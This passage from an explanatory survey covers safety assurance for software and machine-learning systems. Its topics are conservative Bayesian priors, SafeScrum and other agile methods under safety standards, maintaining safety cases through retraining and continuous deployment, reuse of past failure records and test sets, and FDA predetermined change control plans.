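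Others defend the numbers on more modest grounds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* finds significant doubt among practitioners about getting a reliable absolute probability for a whole safety case. Its team still calculates probabilities because it expects them to help compare, for instance, two versions of an argument. Comparisons need less accuracy, but they still fail if a calculation rule distorts one argument's probability more than the other's.

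A third response is to count resolved doubts without turning the count into a percentage. Under a scheme by Goodenough and colleagues, a team that has resolved three of its five doubts, called defeaters, reports "3 out of 5" and must not read this as 60%. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the scheme doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. The scheme also counts a trivial doubt the same as a fatal one, and a team can improve its score by inventing doubts that are easy to resolve.

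Conservative Bayesian inference is less exposed to the objection, because it uses ordinary probability theory and its theorems prove that no prior consistent with the stated beliefs would give a worse answer. Its assumptions can still be challenged. One is the value of θ, and the other is that successive trials are independent, which Salako and Muhammad call approximate at best for a monitor that makes many decisions during one drive.

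### Where could θ come from?

Zhao and colleagues would start with the fraction of systems developed and verified in a similar way that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The assessor should then lower that figure somewhat, in case the records are unreliable. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for past projects, it takes eight comparable projects without a failure to justify a θ of 0.9, and 98 to justify 0.99. Hardly anyone has such records, since the evidence linking process to failure rates is thin even for conventional software.

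For driverless cars, the goal is so strict that the history can't be obtained. Showing with 95% confidence that just one earlier model had met a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 27 billion miles without a fatal accident. Zhao and colleagues don't insist that anyone could justify a prior at that level. Their approach is more practical for machines with modest goals, such as farm vehicles in enclosed fields. With a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, a limit of one in 1,000 and θ = 0.9, about 830 miles without a failure are enough, compared with 3,000 by the standard calculation. A manufacturer could realistically find out whether its earlier machines had met such a goal.

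The design is a second source of prior confidence. Many driverless cars have a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car if the learned part malfunctions. Engineers may be able to build this subsystem without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods, so Zhao and colleagues suggest basing much of the prior confidence on it. Process evidence then applies to conventional software, the kind it was meant for.

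Dong and colleagues propose to fill the gap for learned components with their own estimates, which combine the operational profile with tests on slightly altered images. That would base θ on measurements, but these would be measurements of the product and would depend little on the process. The assessor would also have to avoid counting the same images twice, once in the prior and again as test results.

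If none of this is possible, the assessor can ask experts. Salako and Muhammad describe formal methods for doing so, which a large American study of nuclear risk also used. In one, the assessor describes possible successes and failures and asks the experts how surprised they would be by each, given what they know about the team, its tools and its test results. Such methods make a judgement easier to inspect and less prone to bias, but they don't make it correct. Salako and Muhammad accept that several values of θ may be defensible on the same evidence, and recommend repeating the calculation with each when that happens.

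It is often easier to start from the required reliability and work out how high θ would have to be. The plant in the earlier example needs a shutdown function that fails no more than once in 5,000 demands. After 3,000 demands without a failure, any θ above about 0.25 is enough, and an assessor who trusts the developers at all might accept that θ is that high without settling on an exact figure. If the limit were one failure in 100,000 demands, θ would have to be at least 0.92, and the developers would have to justify that much confidence.

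## Can agile development satisfy safety standards?

Safety standards usually describe development in the order of the V-model, in which a team settles the requirements first and tests the complete system last. Many software teams now practise agile development instead, working in short iterations and revising the requirements as they go. The programmers who summed up this approach in the 2001 Agile Manifesto valued working software over comprehensive documentation, responding to change over following a plan, people over processes, and collaboration with customers over negotiating contracts. Safety assessors depend on most of what the manifesto ranks lower.

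In Scrum, the most popular agile method, the team keeps a prioritised list of work, called the product backlog, and takes items from the top into a "sprint" of two to four weeks. It meets briefly every day, and at the end of the sprint it demonstrates working software and discusses how to work better. The question here is whether a team can build conventional safety-critical software this way, leaving aside the difficulties that machine learning adds.

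### Which conflicts are real?

The order of work is not much of an obstacle to meeting safety standards. *Meshing Agile and Plan-Driven Development in Safety-Critical Software* (Heeager and Nielsen, 2020) explains that the standards present their requirements in V-model order but don't prescribe a life cycle. A team that works in another order has to argue that it still meets the requirements. The need for early design is not much of an obstacle either, because few agile teams start coding without any design. In a 2009 survey with 280 respondents, 70% of agile projects modelled the architecture at the start and 79% modelled the main requirements.

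Agile development does conflict with safety standards over independent testing. The railway software standard EN 50128 requires the tester and the developer to be different people, but many agile programmers write each test themselves just before the code it will check. A programmer who misreads a requirement will then probably make the same mistake in the test and the code, so the test will pass.

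Traceability is also harder to maintain, because every change can break the links between a requirement, its code and its tests. Agile teams regularly refactor code, meaning they restructure it without intending to change its behaviour, and even this can invalidate earlier checks.

Doss (2016), in *Integration of Software Safety Assurance Principles with an Agile Development Method*, reports a deeper objection from the safety consultant Felix Redmill that nobody can analyse the hazards of a system that has no design yet. For example, the pedestrian detector's team can't work out what effect a frozen camera image would have until it has decided whether the radar alone can trigger the brake. If the design develops sprint by sprint, the hazard analysis must too, and an early version may miss a hazard that is expensive to fix later.

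### SafeScrum step by step

The best-known attempt to resolve these conflicts is SafeScrum, a version of Scrum for IEC 61508 proposed in *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software* (Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen, 2012). Its main idea is to use Scrum only for writing the software. Before the first sprint, the team defines the system's scope, analyses its hazards, sets the overall safety requirements and decides the safety integrity level, much as it would in a conventional project.

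The team then divides the requirements between a functional backlog and a safety backlog, because functional requirements change often and safety requirements rarely do. For the detector's braking software, the safety backlog might include "send the brake command within a tenth of a second", and the functional backlog might include "show the driver a warning". The team would cross-reference these two items if both tasks ran on the same computer, since displaying the warning could delay the brake command.

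During a sprint, developers write tests, then code, and record which requirement each piece of code implements. *Agile practices when developing safety systems* (Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane, 2018) adds that independent testers must write at least some of the tests. It also has the team ask at the daily meeting whether any completed work affects safety. If it does, the people with the relevant knowledge stay behind to discuss it, and call in a safety expert or the assessor if they can't resolve it. At the end of the sprint, the team checks the new software against both kinds of requirement. After the last sprint, it validates the whole system once more.

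SafeScrum involves the independent safety validator and assessor much earlier than usual. The validator should attend the discussion at the end of each sprint, and the team consults the assessor as soon as it is unsure what the standard requires. An objection raised in the third week is much easier to address than one raised in the third year. But an assessor who has advised a team for a year may end up judging decisions that he helped to make. Myklebust and colleagues touch on this risk when they warn that people in independent roles should not work too closely with the other teams.

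Changes to safety requirements need a formal impact analysis. Suppose the carmaker wants the detector to react only when a collision is three seconds away instead of four, to reduce ghost braking. This may mean changing a single number in the code, but recorded links connect that number to the requirement that the car must stop in time. The team therefore has to recalculate stopping distances, revisit the hazard analysis and identify the tests to repeat, and should do this before the change enters a sprint.

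Stålhane and colleagues compared Scrum with the 372 items in the software part of IEC 61508. At first, 49 items needed discussion or adaptation. After they designed SafeScrum, 15 remained, seven of which concerned documentation and proof of conformance. The number fell mainly because they moved activities such as high-level planning out of Scrum. Their result shows that Scrum can fit inside a conventional safety process, but it doesn't show that Scrum could replace one.

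They propose using what the team produces anyway as documentation. A photograph of the whiteboard from a test-planning meeting, a printout of the tests and a log of the results could together prove that a testing session took place. At least some IEC 61508 assessors told them that they would accept whiteboard photographs. *SafeScrum*, a short history by SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that helped to develop the method, reports that several certification bodies agreed in 2015 to accept the approach. This is good evidence that agile teams can obtain certificates, but it is little evidence of how often their software fails, because the link between following IEC 61508 and a low failure rate is weak.

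### A safety case that grows

SafeScrum's developers found that the safety case could cause delay. On some projects, the manufacturer issued it up to six months after writing the last code. In 2018, Myklebust and Stålhane therefore published the Agile Safety Case, a method in which the team starts the safety case on the first day and adds to it as information becomes available.

*Agile safety case for vehicle trial operations* (Myklebust, Stålhane and Wu, 2022) applies the method to trials of self-driving shuttle buses, which run at 12 to 30 km/h on fixed routes. The operator begins with a narrow set of permitted conditions and a bus that has just enough features to be useful. The table shows how the main parts of the safety case develop.

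| Part of the safety case | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | The trial, the people responsible and the standards that apply | A short record of each change |
| Description of the vehicle | The basic bus and its sensors | New sensors and driving functions |
| Operational design domain | A few permitted conditions | More conditions as the bus improves |
| Risk assessment | Hazards of the basic bus in those conditions | An update whenever the bus or the conditions change |
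| Rules for the operator | Many restrictions, each linked to a hazard | Fewer restrictions as improvements make them unnecessary |
| Route | A fixed route and a way to keep the bus on it | Usually no growth, since operators have moved to new sites instead |

The rules for the operator allow a limited system to run safely before it is finished. An early rule might forbid driving in heavy rain, and the operator could drop it once better sensors had passed their tests. Speed also matters for security patches. If an impact analysis finds that a patch doesn't affect safety, the manufacturer can install it without revising the safety case.

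Myklebust and his co-authors draw on more than a hundred projects, mainly in rail, and report that this approach makes developers more aware of safety problems. They give no measurements to support this claim, so it is best treated as the opinion of experienced people who also developed the method.

### What happened when teams tried it

Most published evidence is of this kind. In *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development*, Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues (2018) searched a large database and narrowed 1,986 results to 34 relevant papers, published between 2006 and 2017. Five papers mentioned lower costs as a benefit, four mentioned better quality, and three mentioned a better safety culture. Nine mentioned problems with documentation, and nine mentioned problems with planning in advance. These figures count papers that mention an effect and don't measure its size. They also held a workshop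 with experts from six large Swedish companies. The experts were still asking whether evidence about the process or about the product would make the better safety argument.

The most cited industrial case is R-Scrum, used at the Irish company QUMAS. *Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments*, by Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues, studied it through six workshops over 15 months. Sprints lasted three weeks. Within three days of each sprint, quality staff who were independent of the developers audited the work and recorded any failure to follow the procedures and its cause. Under the old process, such audits usually happened no more than once a year. Software tools automatically linked each requirement to its code, reviews and tests, so an auditor could follow the links at any time. Before a release, the team ran a "hardening" sprint to finish the remaining work.

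External audits that used to take two days now took less than one, and often ended with nothing left to correct. This gain supports the claim that an agile team can keep its evidence up to date. But QUMAS makes software for managing documents and regulatory compliance, and the study didn't measure failures in service or harm. Two of its four authors worked for the company. One later paper also gives the case authority it doesn't deserve by describing it as a study of a large automotive company.

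Heeager and Nielsen report a less favorable case, based on 27 interviews over almost two years at a Danish pharmaceutical company. A software team that grew to 30 people used Scrum within a much larger V-model project to build a medical device. The hazard analysis was among the hardest documents to change, so the team had little freedom to revise it as they learned more. Developers were supposed to have a colleague review each task and to test every condition and decision in the code before calling the task finished. Under pressure to add new functions, they often postponed both. Some untested code went into the shared version, and its errors appeared only in system tests, where correcting them was slow.

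Factors other than Scrum also contributed to this. The company had little experience with software, some developers lacked testing skills, and managers chose to put new functions first. The later tests did catch errors before release. Still, the case shows that a rule requiring tests in every sprint doesn't ensure that anyone runs them.

### The Dronology project

The most detailed account of agile hazard analysis comes from a university project to control small drones for emergency services. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, who lead the project, describe a process of ten activities that they call SafetyScrum in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*. A "safety master" decides whether a version is safe enough to release, so that deadlines don't override safety. Unlike SafeScrum, the process makes hazard analysis part of every sprint.

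The team spent about 80 person-hours on an initial hazard analysis for the whole project. Later, six people prepared for a river-rescue demonstration by listing 66 potential hazards in two and a half hours. They left many of these to pre-flight checklists and inspections, and chose 12 to address over three sprints. They wrote seven safety requirements and 34 design decisions from those 12. They planned slightly more effort for testing (48 points on the team's own scale) than for development (42 points).

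Repeating the analysis revealed problems that the first analysis could not have found. When the emergency services asked to launch drones from a boat, the developers realised that an existing command would send each drone back to its launch point, where the boat might no longer be. They changed the command to use a safe place on the river bank. On a visit to the site, they noticed that the take-off area was narrow enough for a small positioning error to tip a landing drone into the water.

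The process also missed a hazard that caused a crash. A human pilot could take control of a drone at any time, a feature the team had tested and used on many flights. Then a new pilot took over with the throttle lever fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team added a requirement that a drone must hover when a pilot takes over, but this was hard to reconcile with the requirement that the pilot have immediate control. As a temporary measure, the team relied on training and added a branch to the safety case with the training manual as evidence. The safety case was up to date again, but the new branch was weak because a manual can't show that pilots will check the lever.

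Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser use the term "safety debt" for safety work that a team has postponed to produce a working version. For example, the team postponed reliable collision avoidance between drones and, until it was ready, allowed test flights only on routes that did not overlap. Recording the debt helps people see the danger, but somebody still has to refuse a release when the debt is too large.

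The authors acknowledge that they developed the process on one project of medium criticality and did not compare it with another method. Their view that it made the product's safety easier to demonstrate is a judgement about the safety argument, not a measure of accidents avoided. A fourth variant of Scrum, S-Scrum, has been tried on student projects. *An Exploratory Study of Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), which describes that trial, notes that most research on the subject was still theoretical.

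### From one team to dozens

Several dozen teams may work on a car's software. Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues (2019) point out in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* that neither SafeScrum nor R-Scrum explains how to divide safety work among the teams. They discussed the problem with three experts, two from carmakers and one from a medical-device company. Three people can't represent an industry, but the experts described concrete difficulties.

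One difficulty was producing a consistent snapshot of all the evidence for an auditor when teams keep their documents in different systems. Another was deciding how large a change must be before the safety case needs a new version. Carmakers also sell many variants of each model, and the safety case must hold for all those on the road. Ten optional features that customers can choose independently give 1,024 combinations. Suppliers add further delay because they often receive a carmaker's revised requirements as a new document and have to update their own records by hand.

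Steghöfer and colleagues suggest dividing the safety case into modules, so that each team can update its own part. Methods for this exist, but the experts' companies weren't using them. Dividing the case also makes it easier to overlook hazards that arise between modules. The medical-device expert also described a regulatory experiment with "pre-certification", in which a regulator approves an organisation and its practices instead of each piece of software. That would speed up releases considerably, but it would rest almost entirely on the assumption that a good process produces safe software.

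### The sceptics and the advocates

Sceptics worry most about hazards that arise from the system as a whole. Stålhane and colleagues argue that analysing small increments gives better results because it is more focused. This seems right for faults within an increment, but the danger in the boat launch came from combining a new feature with an old one. A team that had examined only the new feature would have missed it. An agile team therefore has to re-examine the whole system at intervals, which uses up some of the time it has saved.

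Design can also deteriorate through many small, reasonable changes. According to one paper reviewed by Kasauli and colleagues, uncoordinated changes make software more complex as a project goes on. The agile remedy is refactoring, but in safety-critical software that means rechecking code that has already passed. A team under pressure to release has a reason to put off refactoring, just as the Danish developers put off their tests.

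Advocates reply that the traditional approach has the same weaknesses, and that they stay hidden for longer. Doss and Kelly surveyed 31 practitioners, most of whom had worked on safety-critical systems, and half said that the initial hazard analysis did not always identify safety problems early. If hazards will emerge late, a process that allows the hazard analysis to be revised is better than one that freezes it. This is the advocates' best argument, and the Dronology project supports it, since the team found several hazards only after it had something to fly.

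*Agile in a safety-related environment*, a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, suggests that agile methods may be less useful to an organisation that can't quickly show its software to users and learn from their reactions. A carmaker, for example, can't give drivers an unfinished emergency braking system, so its early feedback has to come from simulators, test tracks and assessors. These may not show how drivers and pedestrians will behave on the road.

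Frequent releases also leave less time to measure reliability. If a team changes its software every three weeks and has to restart the count of failure-free hours each time, 100 copies running day and night would accumulate 50,400 hours per version. Without a failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that the software fails less than once in 16,800 hours, while SIL 1 requires less than once in 100,000 hours. The team can carry over hours from earlier versions only if its impact analysis justifies doing so. Otherwise, it can keep developing in sprints but release less often, freezing one version for long enough to test it.

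## What happens to the safety argument each time the model is retrained?

When engineers change conventional software, they can usually use the recorded links between requirements, code and tests to find the few things they need to recheck. Zeller (2021), in *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps*, outlines a way to automate much of this work. Each component gets its own fault tree, a diagram of how failures inside it or in its inputs lead to failures in its outputs. A tool combines these into one tree for the whole system and repeats the analysis whenever the design changes.

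Retraining produces no such list. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers, and training adjusts them together. Suppose the pedestrian detector's team adds 5,000 images of road workers and retrains. The new network may treat a child at dusk differently, even though the team didn't change the images of children. The recorded links still connect each requirement to the data, but not to particular weights. A cautious analyst therefore has to treat every test result for the old network as out of date.

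A retrained model can score better overall and still be less safe for some people. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians. Retraining cuts the miss rate for everyone else from 5% to 3.5%, but raises it for wheelchair users from 10% to 50%. The overall miss rate still falls, from about 5% to 4%.

Most of the process evidence, by contrast, still applies after retraining, because the data specification, the labelling procedure, the reviewers' competence and the auditor's report haven't changed. A team whose safety case consisted mainly of such evidence would have little to redo, so process arguments take less work to maintain than product arguments. But this evidence would be the same whether retraining had improved the network or damaged it, so it can't show which happened.

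Process evidence is still useful in two ways. A team that has shown its labelling and testing procedures to be sound can trust the results of applying them to the new network. Frequent retraining also gives the process a track record, which processes usually lack. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for past projects, 18 updates, none of which made the detector worse, would justify 95% confidence that the next one won't either. But someone must have measured each update well enough to know that it did not make the detector worse, and the next update must be of a similar kind.

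### The inner and outer loops

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes two loops that keep the argument up to date. In the inner loop, which takes place before release, the team derives safety requirements for the network from those for the car, then collects data, trains the network, evaluates it and tries to improve it. Burton and Herd add a safety analysis to this familiar cycle. Engineers examine the network's errors, work out which could violate a safety requirement, and look for the causes. The results can lead to new requirements, different data or additional tests.

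For SMIRK, this analysis could have started with the rejected images of the construction worker. The team could have added construction workers to the training data, retrained both the network and the check for unfamiliar images, and tested the result on every type of pedestrian. If the network still isn't good enough after several rounds of retraining and testing, the team has to renegotiate the requirements with the engineers responsible for the whole car. They might add a second sensor so that the car could tolerate more misses by the network. Once the team has enough evidence, it writes the safety argument and assesses how much confidence the argument deserves. If the argument has gaps, the team may have to repeat the process.

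The outer loop starts with observations made once the cars are on the road. If these confirm the team's assumptions, the team may be able to relax a restriction, for example by allowing the detector to operate at dusk, but it must repeat the assurance work first. If they contradict an assumption or reveal a new triggering condition, the manufacturer may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until the team has an argument that accounts for the discovery.

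For each update, Burton and Herd want the team to show that improving one property has not degraded another to an unacceptable degree. They give no data on how often retraining causes such degradation. One practical check is to run the old and new networks on the same images and list those that only the old one got right. If there are none among 3,000 representative images, the team can be 95% confident that the new network has introduced errors on fewer than one image in 1,000. To have the same confidence for wheelchair users specifically, the team would need 3,000 representative images of wheelchair users.

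Deciding when to retrain is also difficult. Many monitoring tools raise an alarm when incoming data stop resembling the training data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that these alarms often give little information about the cause. A change of season might require retraining, but a software fault that garbles the images needs a repair, and retraining on the garbled images could make the model worse.

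The loops also have to run fast enough to be useful. *DevOps Safety*, a position paper by Cassel, Beckman and fellow engineers from Scania, Magna and other organisations, warns that much of the assurance work for each release is still manual. They expect that simply combining rapid software releases with traditional safety methods would take many months at best and years at worst. Such delays can themselves be dangerous, because cars on the road keep a known weakness until the corrected version is ready.

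### Finding what a change invalidates

Making the safety case searchable can save time. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the approach for a factory vehicle that uses a camera to trigger its emergency brake. They turn each assumption and item of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula where possible, then tag it and store it in a database.

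For example, the safety case treats ghost braking as a nuisance rather than a danger, because vehicles behind are supposed to keep their distance. Under the corresponding formula, a vehicle that is at least its own maximum braking distance behind won't hit the braking vehicle. The formula's tags include "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If the factory buys heavier vehicles that take longer to stop, an engineer can search for "braking distance" and find this assumption. In some cases the software can recalculate the formula and mark it as false.

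If all the evidence is still valid after retraining, the team updates the stored values and closes the task, perhaps after repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence has become invalid, the team tries to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the argument's structure no longer fits, people have to rewrite the argument. This would happen if the network switched from drawing boxes around objects to labelling every pixel, because it could then fail in different ways.

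Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype that highlights the affected evidence in red on a diagram of the safety case. They don't report how many affected items it finds or how much time it saves. The approach suits changes around the network, such as a narrower corridor or a faster vehicle. It helps much less with retraining, because a search for "detection" would return every test result for the network, and the team would already know those were in doubt.

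*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that analyses of a change's impact tend to be too pessimistic, so engineers repeat work unnecessarily. For a retrained network, pessimism may be justified, because nobody yet has a reliable way to show that the network's performance on a particular group of images is unaffected without testing it on them.

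Abeywickrama and colleagues also built a tool that automatically rewrites part of the safety argument when the results of a mathematical analysis change. They demonstrated it on the design of a robot that inspects a nuclear store, where the analysis calculates the probabilities of different mission outcomes. They have only proposed updating the argument during operation and after modifications. The tool keeps the argument diagram consistent with the analysis, but somebody still has to judge whether the new results are good enough.

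### Making the safety case part of the release process

MLOps is the practice of training, testing, releasing and monitoring machine-learning models in a repeated, largely automated cycle. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, adapt it to a driverless regional train that must detect obstacles on the track. Railway operators now update safety software only every few months or years because reassessment is slow. A learned obstacle detector would probably need more frequent updates, since no training set covers every situation and the surroundings of the track change.

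Under this process, each new model passes through a series of tests:

1. Engineers test the model alone on stored data.
2. They combine it with the train's other software and run the result in simulation.
3. They install it on the real computer with real sensors and repeat the tests.
4. The model runs on a train in "shadow mode", in which it receives real data but controls nothing.
5. The model takes control in test scenarios on a test track.
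6. An independent assessor examines the safety case, which has collected evidence from every earlier step.

Once the train is in service, it monitors itself for unfamiliar situations, enters a safe state if necessary, and sends data back for the next version. Zeller and colleagues want to automate as much of this process as possible, especially the simulations and the tests on real hardware, but they consider it hardly possible to automate the safety analysis completely. They had not yet built or evaluated the automated process when they published it. One important question they list as open is how an assessor can reuse earlier results when the system has changed. Without an answer, assessment may take much longer than retraining, for example if a new model is ready every month but each assessment takes a year.

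Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Safety Factories*, go further and treat the safety case like code. They would store it in the same repository as the software, in a form that computers can check. An automated "safety build" would run alongside each software build and succeed only if every claim had enough evidence. The safety build would fail if the detector's latest test report were missing, or if it used a different limit from the written requirement, as SMIRK's did.

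During development, some evidence will always be missing. Cârlan and colleagues would let a team tolerate known gaps temporarily, as long as the tool keeps them visible. This is sensible for unfinished work, but a team under pressure could leave a temporary exception in place at release. *Safety Factories* is a manifesto and reports no trials, although its authors are trying out the ideas in two software tools.

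Another principle, borrowed from software development, is that the work of checking a change should be proportional to the size of the change, not the size of the system. This works when a programmer edits ten lines of code, but retraining replaces the entire network, so the team has to repeat all the tests of its behaviour. Even if automation makes those tests easy to run, each retraining is still a change to the whole network.

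Another useful precaution is to tie each result to the exact model that produced it. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* does this with a digital fingerprint that changes if the model file changes, so nobody can accidentally present the old network's test results as evidence about the new one. An automatic gate compares the results with a written policy and blocks any release that falls short. The prototype ran on a text system that looks up documents before answering questions, so its success is weak evidence that the method would work for cars or trains.

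Nirujan and colleagues found that this is typical of the field. Many of the studies they reviewed propose a design or a prototype, but few evaluate one in long-term real use. A gate also enforces only the limits people give it. If the policy requires only an overall miss rate below 7%, the gate will approve the network that has become much worse at detecting wheelchair users.

### Updating confidence while the system is in use

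The tools described so far mostly work between releases, but other researchers want the safety case to be updated while the system is operating. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* starts with a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. The method converts this result into a subjective-logic opinion.

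In operation, a monitor examines the camera images in groups of ten. An image counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. A group without violations slightly strengthens belief in the claim that the network performs well. A group with violations immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. Adding a group with three violations to the test results, as three failures and seven successes, would lower the success rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The method reduces belief much more sharply because it is designed to treat a violation as an urgent warning.

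When a simulated car drove past some cones that the network failed to detect properly, confidence fell at once and then recovered slowly. It rose gradually on a stretch without violations, and much of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive. The method therefore behaved as designed, but the test relied on the simulator's record of where every cone was. In a real car, the monitor can't count the cones that the network missed without a second source of information, such as another sensor or people who check recordings. The method also assumes that successive groups of images are independent, which is doubtful when they show the same cones.

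The penalty is deliberately larger than the counts justify, so the result is better understood as an alarm than as an estimate of the failure rate. The proposal is to use it to trigger human oversight, data collection or retraining, and to act only when a drop persists.

A single confidence figure can also hide large differences between conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and keeps a separate record for each. If the system assigns a probability of 80% to one situation and 20% to another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first record and 0.2 to the second. The overall figure weights each situation by how often it occurs.

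In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the method's estimates converged on the correct values over 5,000 trials. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a detector tested on a public collection of driving images. The table shows some of the results for detecting people. As usual, the estimates add one success and one failure to the observed counts.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated share detected |
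|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure is precise but misleading about people walking in fog. With only 22 cases, the true share for fog at dawn or dusk could be from about 10% to 44%, and the range should be wider if many of those people appear in the same few images. Even so, the result is a good reason to restrict the detector's use in fog or collect more data there. The method can't reveal the effect of a condition that nobody recorded, such as dark clothing, and each additional condition multiplies the number of situations.

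Another weakness, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge, is that old observations count as much as new ones, however much retraining has changed the network. Suppose a retrained network detects only half of the next 424 people in clear daylight. Adding these results to the old record would lower the estimate only from 65% to 64%. The team could restart each record after retraining, but it would then know almost nothing about fog for a long time.

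### What is the old version's record worth?

Under IEC 61508, a record of past use counts only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this discards useful evidence, and consider it rare for a small change to make a system much less reliable. Other rules are more lenient. French railway law requires a modified system to be at least as safe overall as the old one, and many new medical devices in the United States qualify for simplified approval if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

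Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what such comparisons can support. Suppose everyone knows that the old detector fails in a proportion p of encounters with pedestrians. The assessor has confidence c that the new version is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, the chance that it fails in the next encounter is at most:

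cp + (1 − c)

The second term is needed because a new version that is worse than the old one might always fail, and nothing in the assessor's stated beliefs rules this out. If p is one in 1,000 and c is 99%, the bound is about 11 in 1,000, of which about 10 in 1,000 comes from the 1% doubt about the new version.

A short test removes most of that doubt, because a detector that fails often would soon fail in the test. The table shows the results of the same worst-case reasoning after 100 representative encounters without a failure.

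| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Bound before testing | Bound after 100 successful encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 501 in 1,000 | 3.8 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 101 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 11 in 1,000 | 1.04 in 1,000 |

Someone who ignored the old version and began with no opinion would put the chance of failure after the same test at 1 in 102, or 9.8 in 1,000. The old record therefore helps a great deal, even for an assessor with only moderate confidence in the update. But the bound can't fall below the old version's 1 in 1,000, however long the test, because the assessor has expressed no belief about how much better the new version might be.

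In practice nobody knows the old version's failure rate exactly, so an assessor has only beliefs about it. Littlewood and colleagues show that reusing those beliefs for the new version is optimistic once test results come in, even if she is certain that the new version is no worse. Suppose she is 90% sure that the old version fails once in 10,000 encounters, and otherwise it fails once in 100. If she applies the same beliefs to the new version, 500 successful encounters almost rule out the higher rate, and the estimated chance of failure is 1.1 in 10,000. But if the old version failed once in 100 encounters, the new one might have improved to once in 500, and it could then easily survive the test. Allowing for this raises the estimate to 1.8 in 10,000.

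Justifying c is harder, and Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of grounds for it. A program will probably fail less often after engineers remove a known fault, although repairs sometimes introduce new ones. Better development methods are weaker grounds, because they produce better systems in general but can still produce a bad one. The strongest grounds come from adding an independent safety device that can only intervene, because the new system should then fail only where the old one already did.

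Retraining rarely provides grounds as strong as these, because it may correct some failures while creating new ones. A team that wants to keep its statistical record might do better to leave the old network in place and add a second detector that can also trigger the brake. As long as the old network still works as before, the combined system can't miss anyone the old system would have detected. But it can produce more ghost braking, so the record for that danger would not carry over.

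Even if c is justified, it applies only to the overall failure rate. The network that got better for most people and much worse for wheelchair users would still count as "no worse than before".

### Using the same test images again

Because old results carry over so poorly, it makes sense to test every new network. Teams usually reuse the same stored images for this, because images are expensive to collect and label. The more often they reuse them, the weaker the evidence a pass provides.

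If a team tests k networks on the same cases, each one that is too dangerous has its own chance of passing by luck. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000. To keep the risk that any dangerous network passes below 5%, the number of cases without a failure must be at least:

ln(k/0.05) / 0.001

For 20 networks, that is about 6,000 cases, compared with 3,000 for one. This is a modest increase, but the 6,000 figure assumes that the team decided how to build all 20 before it saw any results.

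In continuous development, each result influences the next network. Suppose the team learns only whether each network passed or failed. The number of networks it might build next doubles with each result, reaching about a million after 20 rounds. For a million networks, the formula gives about 16,900 cases. If developers can see which images the network got wrong, the number of possible networks becomes so large that the formula gives no useful guarantee. They may be correcting only the network's answers to those images.

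SMIRK's test data would lose value in this way if the team acted on the test results. Once the team adjusts the system until it handles the construction worker well, it can no longer use him to test how the system copes with an unfamiliar person. A team can slow this loss by keeping the final test images with independent testers, reporting as little as possible to the developers and replacing some of the images at each release. But the developers also need to know why their network fails, so they need a separate set of images to learn from. A safety case should therefore record how often the team has used each set and what the developers learned from it, because a reader can't reconstruct this process evidence from the latest test report.

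### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can avoid reviewing every retrained model by approving a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in 2022, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI.

The plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, and specifies the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol.

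For example, the plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in adults' brain scans might allow retraining on images from new models of scanner, on condition that the new version detects at least as many strokes as the current one and raises no more false alarms. A version that failed this test could not be released under the plan, and neither could one extended to children. Changes outside the plan follow the usual rules, which require the manufacturer to get a new review if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new review too.

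The FDA is approving a process here, since the future models don't exist yet when it decides. But the process includes a measured test that each model must pass, which makes it much stronger than a certificate of good practice. The process also sets the acceptable failure rate before anyone has seen the new model's results, which reduces the temptation to choose a limit the model already meets.

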